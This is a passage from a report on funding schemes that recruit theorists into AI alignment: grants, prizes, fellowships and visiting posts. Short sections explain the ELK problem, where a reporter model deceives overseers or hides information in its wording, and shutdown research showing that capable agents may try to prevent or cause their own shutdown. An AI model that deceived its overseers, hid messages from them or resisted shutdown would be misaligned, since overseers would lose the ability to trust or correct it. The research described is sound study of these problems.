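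Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, is another possible recruit, and her project shows how hard it is to spot relabelled work. She and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed Energy Conserving Descent, a method for training neural networks whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. Ordinary training methods work well, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. According to UK AISI, the project will test the method at a meaningful scale, then examine whether its predictability can help steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions. The test at scale would make sense without any interest in alignment, but the steering question is new, so whether the project is more than relabelled work depends on whether the researchers get that far.

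Kahn's project is less closely related to alignment. He will use simulated data from high-energy physics, where the true underlying quantities are known, to test theories of how AI systems learn and how they improve with scale. This could eventually help alignment, but so could almost any good theory of learning. If his later papers are about learning in general, they won't count as alignment research under the test used here.

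### The Canadian awards

The four Canadian grants had different terms. Brooks reports that each is worth $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. If those are Canadian dollars, that is a little under £90,000, about a fifth of the project's apparent average. The recipients also get computing and expert support. The four grants total $660,000 for one year or $1.32 million for two, so the $1 million in the title presumably includes some of that support or assumes that only some of the grants continue.

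Like OpenAI's student grants, these grants are short for anyone who wants to change field. The Tübingen award lasts two years, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen says it pays for five researchers to work on the project full time. The Canadian funders may not have been looking for people who needed to change field, though, because three of their four grantees already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which go to established AI researchers.

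### Company money

Anthropic backed the project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. A possible objection is that companies building the most capable systems are funding research into how dangerous those systems are, and could steer it towards questions they like. Of the companies' contributions, only OpenAI's has a published size. It is about 21% of the £27 million, enough for around 12 average projects.

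OpenAI says that its $7.5 million does not influence how UK AISI selects projects. The dates support this for the agenda, because UK AISI published its questions in July 2025, almost seven months before OpenAI joined. By the time the money arrived, UK AISI also had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

The rules did allow funders to influence the assessment, however. UK AISI told applicants that each funder in the consortium "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic was a member during the assessment, so it had the right to do this, but whether it did is not public. One adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, although the advisers' role was to guide the project's direction, and there is no sign that he favoured OpenAI's interests.

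From what we know, the awards don't look like capture. Bengio's Scientist AI is an alternative to the autonomous agents that the companies are building. Van Roy is modelling how ordinary training might lead to catastrophe. The agenda also includes impossibility results, which could embarrass a company that relied on the method in question. OpenAI says it made the grant partly because outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans.

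Funders are more likely to influence research through what applicants expect than through a veto. A theorist who hopes to win funding again knows who the backers are and may choose a topic to suit them. UK AISI could easily address this by publishing which funder paid for which project and whether any funder had scored the applications. Outsiders could then see whether company money had gone to a particular kind of research.

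### The second round

In February the UK government promised that a second round would open in the summer, and UK AISI's agenda page still listed it in March. In June, members of the team that had run the project left the institute. By mid-August UK AISI had posted that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

UK AISI gives no reason. The departures may have contributed, since the project relied on staff to write the agenda, advise the finalists and support the grantees. Money is another possible explanation, because a second round would have needed new commitments from the consortium if the first used up the whole £27 million.

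For researchers who missed the first round, the main funding still available from UK AISI seems to be the Challenge Fund, which also supported Nayebi's work. At the end of May UK AISI also listed a programme on the risks AI poses to society's infrastructure, which had funded 20 projects but was closed. The Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations, so an independent mathematician can't apply alone. UK AISI set it up for AI security broadly, including cyber-attacks and misuse, so a theorist has to argue that her question fits.

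The gap is a serious problem for a programme that was trying to change people's careers. More than 700 applicants had thought about alignment enough to propose a project but received no funding. Some were probably theorists who would have reapplied with a better proposal. Any who spent the summer of 2026 waiting for the call have now made other plans for the academic year. The departures may also affect the winners, since the newcomers among them were relying on that team for advice.

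### Papers so far

One paper is known to credit the Alignment Project. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) thanks the project and Coefficient Giving for grants. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning, and some developers use it to teach a model how they want it to behave. The paper cites recent posts by alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is encouraging that money partly from those companies has gone to testing a technique they have studied themselves. But the paper is experimental, so it doesn't show whether the call brought in theorists.

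The first known paper is, unsurprisingly, experimental. Its researchers used AI systems to help run the experiments, generate data and draft the appendices, which must have saved time. A theorist who started in February would have had less than eight months, so the lack of theory papers is almost no evidence of failure.

Every grantee must send UK AISI a final report on the findings and their impact. These reports will arrive just as the funding ends, too early to show whether grantees continue the work.

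## Prizes for solving stated problems

A funder offering a prize publishes a question, lets anyone answer it, and then pays for the answers it likes, so the other entrants work unpaid. Grant funders instead pay before anyone knows whether an idea will work.

Prizes suit newcomers in one respect, because the funder can judge the answer without considering the entrant's record. But the judges have to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so prizes work best for precisely stated problems. If the judges have to use their discretion, an entrant's chance of winning depends on their taste as well as the entrant's ability.

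### What an entrant can expect to earn

Suppose a professor of complexity theory is thinking about trying for a $50,000 prize. The numbers are invented:

- the problem would take her 300 hours;
- she has a 15% chance of solving it;
- if she does, there is one chance in three that somebody else gets there first;
- her time is worth $100 an hour, which is what she could earn as a consultant.

Suppose a theorist has a 10% chance of winning a $50,000 prize, and the attempt would take time worth $30,000. Her expected winnings are $5,000, and the prize would have to be $300,000 for the money alone to justify the attempt. She might work on the problem anyway because it is interesting or would make a good paper, but then the prize has had little effect on her decision. The money also arrives too late to pay a doctoral student to help her.

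A student who can write a short entry in 25 hours, with a 16% chance of winning about $8,000, does much better, with expected earnings of around $50 an hour. These figures are close to the real ones from ARC's 2022 contest. Contests with short entries and many small prizes should therefore attract students and hobbyists, and this is roughly what has happened.

### ARC's contest on latent knowledge

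The contest came a year before the main recruiting effort and set the pattern for later ones. It was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows when people cannot check. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond that people watch through a camera, and a thief might tamper with the camera. People train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the system knows, but they can only reward answers that look right to them. A reporter that describes what someone watching the camera would believe can score as well in training as one that tells the truth.

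The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up its *Prizes for ELK proposals* contest as a game in which an entrant proposed a training method and ARC tried to describe a possible world where it would fail. Any method that avoided every failure ARC had already published earned $5,000, even if ARC then found a new way for it to fail. The top prize of $50,000 was for a promising method that ARC had not considered or could break only with a new idea.

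One popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI system, in the hope that the truth would be the most useful thing to say. ARC objected that the reporter could pass information through its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by limiting how much information an answer could carry beyond its meaning, and by requiring answers to be consistent with each other. ARC then imagined a reporter that hid information in claims nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It gave prizes to the proposals that had made this last counterexample necessary.

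Another objection drew on cryptography. A proposal might try to detect a dishonest reporter by looking for signs that it was simulating a person, but someone could in principle scramble a program thoroughly enough to hide them. A professional cryptographer could have contributed a lot on this point.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, so the contest was an expensive way to get new ideas.

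Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC", which then had two researchers. He warned that most entrants would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. His own proposals took him 20 to 30 hours and would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists the people who shared the first $70,000. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. He later joined ARC, but he was already at OpenAI when he entered, so he was not a newcomer or an outsider. Sam Marks, who won $20,000, was a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard and now works at Anthropic. He moved from mathematics into alignment, but it is unclear how much the prize influenced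 this. None of the named first-round winners seems to have been an established academic theorist.

More than four years later, most of the lasting work on the question has come from ARC, which moved on to narrower mathematical problems, including its no-coincidence conjecture.

### Two essay contests on goals and shutdown

In late 2022 AI Alignment Awards announced two contests. One was about goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about how to build a capable agent that lets people shut it down. The organisers offered up to $100,000 and said the contests were mainly for people who had never done alignment research. Entries could be as short as 500 words.

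Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest. The two contests together drew 118 submissions, and seven won final prizes totaling $61,000, the largest of which was $16,000. The average prize money per submission was less than half the average per ELK proposal.

Academics criticised the contests as soon as they opened. Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, expected the large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community to "look pretty fishy to established researchers". Another commenter pointed out that the four judges seemed to have one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference between them. The organisers replied that they had not designed the contests to attract established researchers, and that they thought the problems were still too poorly defined for precise grading criteria. This is a fair defence, but such poorly defined problems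 are also a reason to doubt that a prize was the right tool.

Some winners submitted theorems. According to AI Alignment Awards, Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable requirements on an agent conflict. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. The second is that if one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer that action, because otherwise it would give up score to change its chance of being shut down.

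These invented numbers show how the two requirements lead the agent in a circle:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The agent prefers A to B because the chance of shutdown is the same and 9 is more than 2, and it prefers C to D for the same reason. It prefers B to C and D to A because the first option in each pair scores higher in both cases. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best choice. Any proposal for a shutdownable agent has to give up one of the requirements.

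Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, won the $16,000 prize. He proved two theorems which imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He then chose to drop the assumption of completeness, which implies that an agent with no preference between two options will take whichever one gains a small bonus. Thornley wants agents to have a gap in their preferences between earlier and later shutdown, so that they still have no preference when either option gains a bonus. Such an agent would have no reason to spend resources on changing the time of its shutdown.

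He wrote in his entry that he intended to keep investigating the problem. He has since published on it in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, trained simple agents to have preferences of this kind. His is the best candidate for a case in which one of these contests led to sustained outside research. In 2023, however, he also held a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The fellowship paid him to think about the subject for months, so it probably contributed more to his later work than the prize did.

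At the other extreme, Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, won $6,000 for a study in which language models wrote tests for other language models. The study is useful, but it would surely have existed without the contest. (Perez was an adviser to the contests, so the other three shared the money.)

### A prize for learning theorists, and prizes on forums

ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, aimed its prize more directly at theorists. It offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme led by Vanessa Kosoy. The deadline was 1 October 2023, and ALTER said it might also offer the winner a research job.

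One eligible topic was reinforcement learning with traps, which are mistakes that a learner can't undo. Much of the standard theory assumes that a learner can try everything and recover. If one of two doors is fatal, a learner can't find out which by opening both, so it needs prior knowledge or a safe policy to start from. ALTER suggested that entrants study how hard it is to compute the best policy in a world with traps when the policy can use only limited memory. Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, had considered a similar question before he joined OpenAI.

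The eligible work was real mathematics, and its questions were much clearer than those in the essay contests. But by the arithmetic above, a single prize for the best contribution is a poor bet for a professor, and the agenda takes a long time to learn. It is unclear whether anyone won.

Researchers also post much smaller bounties on LessWrong. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about when two definitions of a shared summary of data are nearly equivalent. An offer of $500 is unlikely to make anyone change fields, and it mostly reaches people who already read the forum. Bounties like this are a cheap way to get help with a lemma and shouldn't be judged as recruitment.

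Even larger forum prizes seem to attract fewer entries when organisers repeat them. Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes a contest for alignment work in general that received 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10. The organisers named a lack of prestige and demands on their time as bottlenecks. Commenting on *Announcement*, the post that named the fourth round's winners, an entrant suggested that the early winners' polished entries had discouraged newcomers. He had felt this himself in the second round and thought he would probably have stopped if the prize had been his only motivation.

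### A contest that a computer can score

ARC's second contest, launched in 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd, avoids most of the arguments about judges. As described in the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants design algorithms to predict the average output of a neural network with random weights. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. Entrants have to do better by using the weights.

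A single neuron shows why this might be possible. Suppose it multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. The total has standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the neuron's average output is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99.$$

A one-line formula gives the exact answer, while estimating it from 65,000 random inputs would typically leave an error of about 0.01. The formula is no longer exact in later layers, because the inputs there are not independent or normally distributed.

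The final phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and allows entrants $2^{41}$ arithmetic operations for each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One run takes roughly 34 million operations, so the limit allows about 65,000 runs. Sampling is hard to beat at that scale, but it improves slowly, since halving its error takes four times as many runs. A method that reads the weights might therefore eventually help with very rare failures. The challenge uses random networks as a first step toward developing such methods for trained networks, which AIcrowd says is the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

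The White-Box Estimation Challenge offers more than $150,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Theorists can enter without knowing anything about alignment or persuading a committee that their idea is good. But they have to submit a working program rather than a proof, which is what they usually produce.

Precise scoring creates its own problem because people optimise the score. AIcrowd tightened the rules for the final phase so that code it had accepted earlier can now lead to disqualification. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also reserved $30,000 to award at its discretion for the ideas that most improve its understanding. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code that a language model has optimised, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. Entrants may use language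 models, and the model could contribute more than the entrant to some winning programs. The contest could therefore produce a good algorithm without bringing anyone into the field.

The final phase closes on 17 October 2026, so it is far too early to say whether any entrant will continue.

### Prizes for work already done

Most famous scientific prizes reward past achievements. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied what happens to a topic after one of its leading researchers wins such a prize. They linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers.

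They compared each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize. They matched the topics on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers, and used a difference-in-differences analysis, like the one in the study of the cancelled conference, to see whether the topics diverged afterwards.

Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced about 40% more papers than their matches and attracted 37% more new researchers, nearly half of whom were publishing their first paper. However, only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches. In a subsample of biomedical topics, differences in funding from the US National Institutes of Health did not explain the pattern.

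Jin and colleagues call this an association and don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. A prize committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before its publication figures show it, and matching on past growth can't correct for that.

The result is also weak evidence about prizes for open problems. A young researcher who sees a prize for past work learns that the subject already has results and that people can build a career on it, whereas she learns from a prize for an open problem that the problem is hard and that she will probably earn nothing. Prizes for past work are rare in alignment. ARC gave a few small ones for ideas published before its contest, and Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 for a report on a forecasting tournament that it had not funded.

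In the study, prizes with money were associated with only about 2% more growth in citations than prizes without, after controls. Growth was much more strongly associated with how recently the winner had begun the work, and it was also higher for prizes within one discipline than for general ones. If the association is even partly causal, a modest annual award from a complexity theory conference for the best recent theorem on alignment might attract more theorists than another contest with a six-figure pool, and would be cheap to try.

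## Fellowships, visiting posts and multi-year grants to individuals

Fellowships, visiting posts and grants to individuals pay for a named person's time, for months or years, without requiring a particular result. A prize pays for an answer after somebody has found it. Applicants for project grants have to say what they will work on, while fellows can spend the first few months deciding.

These schemes differ in how long they last and in who chooses the problem. On a visit of a few weeks or months, the host usually supplies the problem and the people to discuss it with. A fellowship for a doctoral student or postdoc lasts a year or more, and the fellow normally chooses a question with a supervisor. A grant for a professor's group typically lasts three or four years. The professor decides what the group works on, and most of the money pays for other people.

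### Why time might matter more than project money

The argument for these schemes runs like this:

1. A theorist's main expense is her own time.
2. Alignment has few well-stated problems, so a newcomer needs months of reading and conversation before she has a question worth proposing.
3. A project grant requires the question first, so it favours people who are already in the field or who bring an old question with them.
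4. Someone who works on alignment every day can shorten the search, because they know what others have tried and why it failed.
5. So time near a good mentor is worth more to a newcomer than the same money for a project.

UK AISI's numbered list of questions is an attempt to bypass the second step. The fourth step relies on the mentors knowing which questions matter, and that is doubtful in a field this young.

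Aaronson's career is the best evidence for the second and third steps. A week before he started at OpenAI, he had three possible projects and no plan, so he could hardly have written a convincing proposal for a project grant.

### Two years at OpenAI

His move began on his blog, where commenters asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. Aaronson treated the question as hypothetical and said he would need a technical problem that intrigued him. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

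Aaronson and OpenAI agreed on a one-year leave from June 2022. Aaronson would work mostly from home in Texas, keep 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students there, and then return to quantum computing, which he called his "main intellectual love". He gave up teaching his introductory quantum course that year, and wrote that concern for the students who were counting on it made him hesitate more than anything else. He also signed a non-disclosure agreement. When critics asked whether OpenAI only wanted his name, he said that he couldn't prove otherwise and that people would have to judge him by his work.

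Aaronson's leave lasted two years. He says that when the alignment team recruited him, it was most excited about using complexity theory to make debate work. His best-known result from the period was instead a method for watermarking text, which OpenAI never deployed and which isn't alignment research in the sense used here.

In *Openness on OpenAI*, a post from May 2024, he also wrote that he had identified a few open problems in complexity theory motivated by AI safety. One class of them came up both in work on the internals of neural networks and in experiments meant to show that quantum computers can beat ordinary ones. This kind of overlap makes it much easier for a quantum theorist to move into alignment, since she can publish the result in her old field too, but it also makes it harder to tell whether she has moved. He told a commenter that requests to formalise something were "a dime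 a dozen", while precise conjectures waiting for a proof were much rarer.

By then Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, had left OpenAI. His leave was ending that summer anyway, and he had a chair in Texas to return to. He wrote that avoiding AI safety for 15 years now seemed "a huge mistake", and that he would recruit students, apply for grants and move at least some of his academic work to the subject.

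He had planned to return to quantum computing full time after the leave, but by the end he intended to build a group. A one-off workshop or a $50,000 prize seems unlikely to have that effect. But this is only one person, and by his own account much of his change of mind came from GPT-3 and similar systems before the leave began.

### The group in Austin

In spring 2025, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* announced that Aaronson had a grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to build up a group at the University of Texas at Austin. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the grant as $1,650,000 over three years, or $550,000 a year. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year with the university's overheads and a postdoc $150,000 (both are guesses), two of each would cost $500,000 a year.

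He already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working in this direction. They mostly studied topics he had thought about at OpenAI, such as what one can learn from a network's weights, hidden backdoors, and how models behave on inputs unlike their training data.

A reader asked why a proof-based approach should be more useful than what engineers do, and worried that theorists were choosing subjects that looked important. Aaronson replied that theoretical computer science had laid the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth investigating whether it could help here. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer and his main alternative was probably moral philosophy or political advocacy. This last point is a better argument for funding him than for funding theory. Experimental alignment research loses little when someone with 25 years in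 complexity theory works on theorems, but a 22-year-old student could still learn to do experiments.

The money also arrived when other funding was getting scarce. Aaronson had applied for several grants to continue his quantum work, but cuts at the US National Science Foundation, which had just halved its graduate fellowships, made him doubt he would get them. Cuts like these may bring more theorists to alignment than arguments about its importance do. They also make it more likely that theorists will present their existing work as alignment research, because losing their usual funding gives them a strong reason to do so.

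Aaronson may be the most prominent theorist the field has recruited, but he doesn't pass the test of sustained outside research. He worked for an AI company when he was new to the field, and he was no longer new by the time he was an outside researcher with a grant. Taking the leave and the grant together, though, he has done what recruiters hope for. He has kept working on alignment for more than four years, the last two from a university.

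Whether the group lasts depends more on the students. The only paper known to credit the grant is *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025), which does preliminary work on a conjecture that ARC posed. Aaronson wrote it with John Dunbar, an undergraduate. It appeared a year ago this month, so a second paper by Dunbar could count from now until October 2027.

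Aaronson's homepage listed eight current doctoral students in July 2026, but not all of them are alignment researchers. One, Ryan Anselm, gives his interests as quantum information, theoretical computer science and their links to physics. Aaronson's own listed interests are still quantum computers and complexity theory, and every course listed since his return has been on quantum computing. He told the London conference that he had been "moonlighting" in alignment, which seems accurate.

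The same list shows that eight of Aaronson's 16 doctoral graduates are now professors, at places such as Stanford, Chicago and Waterloo, which is the best argument for paying a professor. Nearly all of them trained in quantum computing or complexity theory, and they now train students of their own. If even two alignment students did the same, alignment would have two more university groups that could take on doctoral students, which no ten-week visit is likely to achieve. A professor of Aaronson's standing probably attracts unusually strong students, so an average group would do worse.

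Recruiting through doctorates is also slow. Doctoral applicants to American computer science departments apply in December and start the following August or September. A student who heard Aaronson's talk in October 2025 could start no earlier than autumn 2026, and might finish in 2031. If the three years of funding began around the announcement, they will run out in 2028, with more than half of that doctorate still to pay for. The two-year postdocs that Aaronson advertised for autumn 2026 would also slightly outlast the grant.

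Some of the group's influence may not show up in its own papers. Zhiyang Xun, a co-author of the paper on sensitive debates, is a fourth-year doctoral student in Austin who now works mainly on how to supervise increasingly capable AI systems. Two other theorists, Eric Price and David Zuckerman, advise him, and no public record connects him to the grant. A famous colleague in the same department may have helped students like Xun by making the subject respectable, or Xun may have become interested by reading the earlier papers on debate.

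### A consulting shop and its customers

Aaronson offered to run the group as a "consulting shop" for other people's alignment problems, and anyone with a problem need only send an email. Usually, a funder writes the questions and theorists apply to answer them.

Aaronson's approach of taking problems from people in alignment works only if they have problems that a theorist can recognise as such. By Aaronson's account such problems are rare, and the only group publicly known to have brought him any so far is ARC. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, posed the conjecture behind the paper with Dunbar, and Eric Neyman of ARC supplied the question about digests of training data that Aaronson described in London. Other groups may have brought him problems that he hasn't mentioned. The grant is described as work on AI safety and complexity theory in general, but a large part of the publicly visible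 work extends ARC's research programme. This is partly because Christiano was once Aaronson's undergraduate student, and partly because few other alignment groups state conjectures.

### Ten weeks at ARC

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has its own, much shorter scheme. It takes visiting researchers all year round, typically for ten weeks, and looks mainly for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science. ARC says most of its team first joined as visitors.

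The visit serves as a long job interview. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023), ARC expected to invite around half of its visitors to join full time. In a more recent notice, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, it expects to invite one third to one half, and wants people who can start by the end of 2026. The change may mean that ARC has become choosier or that it now takes more chances on visitors. ARC has not published how many visitors came, how many it invited to stay or how many accepted.

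Even so, a visit looks like a better way to hire than a contest. ARC pays most people between $150,000 and $400,000 a year. At the bottom of that range, a ten-week visit costs about $29,000, so ARC could have paid for nine visits with the $274,000 it spent on prizes for its latent knowledge contest. By ARC's own expectation, three or four of the nine would have led to an offer. At the top of the range, the same money would have paid for only three visits. Both figures leave out the time researchers spend looking after visitors, which may well cost more than the visitors' pay.

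The visit exists to fill jobs, so by design it does little for outside research. Visitors who join the staff work on questions ARC has set. Those who might continue at a university are the half or more whom ARC doesn't invite to join, and those who decline. They have spent ten weeks learning what the open problems are, and many return to a salaried post in a department. It would be easy to ask them two years later whether they still work on any of those problems, which would be a better measure of how well the visits recruit theorists than the number of hires.

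Some visits are less formal. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, describes two weeks at ARC at the invitation of Mike Winer, a physics postdoc. The visitor had known of ARC since it was founded in 2021 and had always been curious about it, but thought its work was unusually abstract compared with other AI safety research. A visit may be a good way to overcome that kind of hesitation, but this account is little evidence of how to reach theorists who have never heard of ARC.

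### Fellowships for students

MATS, the mentoring programme discussed earlier, also sends fellows to ARC. In *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, MATS asks for mathematical maturity at the level of a strong undergraduate at a leading university, and for people who might want to join ARC full time by September 2027. It would also like fellows who can "do productive research in the absence of formal problem statements". This is an unusual request, since mathematics courses consist largely of such statements, and it suggests that finding the problem is a large part of the work.

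MATS promises each fellow at ARC at least an hour a week with a mentor, and says that two or three hours are not uncommon. Over ten weeks that comes to between 10 and 30 hours, plus whatever the fellow learns in the office. By comparison, a doctoral student who sees her supervisor for an hour a week, 40 weeks a year, gets 200 hours in five years. One of the ARC mentors did a doctorate in computational complexity at Stanford before moving to AI safety.

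Leon Lang, a doctoral student in Amsterdam who has been through MATS himself, favours universities in this comparison. He thinks the years of mentoring in a doctorate are probably often necessary to develop good research taste. This seems right for a 22-year-old, but it applies less to a postdoc in complexity theory, who already has taste in her own field and mainly needs to learn which alignment questions are worth working on. Short visits therefore make more sense for people who have finished their training, and long fellowships for people who haven't.

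Most professors who have years to spend supervising a student are in departments where nobody works on alignment. Open Philanthropy has tried to deal with this by funding a named student together with a named professor. Besides the Princeton grant for two of Elad Hazan's students, it gave Stanford $153,820 for alignment research by Clark Barrett, a professor who works on software that proves properties of programs, and his student Scott Viteri. The student keeps a supervisor with relevant expertise, and both have a reason to learn more about alignment. This is a cheap way to recruit, at roughly the price of one of OpenAI's one-year student grants, though neither person is likely to know at the start whether they have picked a good problem.

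The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, also offers fellowships for doctoral students. Nathaniel Sauerberg, who works on algorithmic game theory in Austin, holds one. Before that, he took part in MATS, visited Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and spent a summer as a fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is concerned with conflict between AI systems and other causes of large-scale suffering.

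All four schemes can claim him as an alumnus, and a survey of each would record a success, but at most one of them can have brought him into the field. The others may have kept him there, which is also worth paying for, since a student with one summer's funding and nothing afterwards has to go back to whatever her supervisor has a grant for. A funder, especially one that supports several of the programmes, can still mistake one researcher for four separate successes.

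MATS has presented some of its alumni on its website. Thomas Larsen spent two cohorts there, with John Wentworth and with Nate Soares of MIRI, who both work on the theoretical side of the field. He continued at MIRI, then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and later joined the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. Nina Panickssery went to Anthropic. MATS presumably chose these alumni because it is pleased with their careers, but neither is a theorist working on alignment at a university.

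### Two kinds of economics

Economists looking for an AI-related fellowship, and anyone counting such fellowships, need to check what each one is for. Much of the economics of AI concerns AI's effect on wages, firms and growth. The economic theory of alignment deals with the AI systems themselves, for example what contract to offer an agent that might sabotage its employer.

One can usually tell whether an economist's work on AI is alignment research by asking if there would still be anything to study if every AI system reliably did what its users intended. Whether AI replaces junior programmers would still be an open question, and perhaps a more urgent one. An economist who designs rules for a deceptive AI adviser would have nothing left to study. This report counts only the second kind of work, so a fellowship on AI and jobs could attract many excellent economists without adding anything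 to alignment.

No known fellowship is reserved for economists who want to work on alignment theory. UK AISI published its questions for them on the Alignment Forum in *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), as part of a call for projects, and Bergemann and Morris entered the field through that call. Senior professors can do this because they have permanent posts and can take up a new question while their old work continues. Open Philanthropy also funds AHOI, a broader alignment initiative at the University of Texas in which Aaronson takes part. AHOI lists 13 faculty members, including one economist and four philosophers.

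Younger theorists of this kind have mostly found positions through computer science. Sauerberg is in a computer science department. Neyman did his doctorate at Columbia with Tim Roughgarden, a leading researcher in algorithmic game theory, and then joined ARC.

For a doctoral student in economics, the obstacle is probably the job market. American departments hire new economists largely on the strength of one paper, and a student who spends two years on a paper about AI oversight risks having nobody on the hiring committee see it as economics. A ten-week visit doesn't reduce that risk, but a two-year postdoc after the doctorate might, since she could write the conventional paper first and the AI oversight paper afterwards. Judging from public announcements, nobody offers such a postdoc, though it would be cheap to fund.

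### Few people and one host

The critics' claim that these schemes reach few people for the money isn't obviously true. The money for Aaronson's group would have paid for eight of OpenAI's Fast Grants at their $200,000 average, and the group might easily include eight people over three years, counting undergraduates.

The number of mentors is a tighter limit than money. If a host has ten researchers and each can mentor two visitors a year, it can take 20 people a year however much anyone donates. By comparison, UK AISI's call drew more than 800 applications in six weeks. Doubling the number of visitors would halve the attention each one gets or greatly reduce the hosts' own research. If visitors who stay become mentors, the host can take more people, but that takes years and keeps everyone in the same building.

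I think dependence on one host is the more serious objection, and events since 2022 support it. OpenAI's alignment team broke up while Aaronson was on leave there. Christiano has since left ARC. The team that ran the Alignment Project left UK AISI four months after announcing the awards. In any of these cases, a fellow who had moved to Berkeley or London to work with particular people could have lost those colleagues and most of the reason for being there.

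Aaronson got through the gap in funding because he had never resigned from his university. He went home in the summer of 2024 and had new funding within about a year. In the meantime, his salary didn't depend on alignment work. A postdoc in the same position would have had to take the next job she could get, most likely in her old field. This is a reason to pay people where they already work and have them visit mentors for a few weeks at a time, rather than ask them to move. But that arrangement also favours theorists with tenure, who are the least likely to need the money.

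## Four research problems followed from first statement to later papers

This section starts from four research problems and traces the people who worked on each. Judging a programme by its grantees' papers is easier, since most programmes have a record of whom they paid, but it misses people whom no programme recruited. The four problems are watermarking, debate, ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and the economics of controlling AI agents, all of which have enough public history to trace. They are among the best known, so the average question in a grant call has probably attracted less work.

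### Watermarking

Aaronson began working on watermarking in 2022, shortly after he started at OpenAI. He wanted a watermark that could be detected with a secret key and didn't make the text worse. Watermarking doesn't count as alignment in this report, but it is a useful comparison because it quickly drew in cryptographers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token, and ordinary software then picks one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random pick. A pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, takes the last few tokens and a candidate token and returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The software chooses the token with the largest value of

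$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Suppose a sentence begins "The sky was", and the model considers only three words. The numbers are invented:

| Next word | $p_i$ | $r_i$ | $r_i^{1/p_i}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.60 | $0.60^2 = 0.36$ |
| grey | 0.25 | 0.30 | $0.30^4 \approx 0.01$ |
| clear | 0.25 | 0.80 | $0.80^4 \approx 0.41$ |

The software writes "clear". With a different key it might have written "blue", and averaged over all possible values of $r$, each word wins exactly as often as the model intended. The chance that $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is below $m$ is $m^{p_i}$, so the chance that token $i$ wins is

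$$\int_0^1 p_i\, m^{p_i-1} \prod_{j \neq i} m^{p_j}\, dm = \int_0^1 p_i\, dm = p_i,$$

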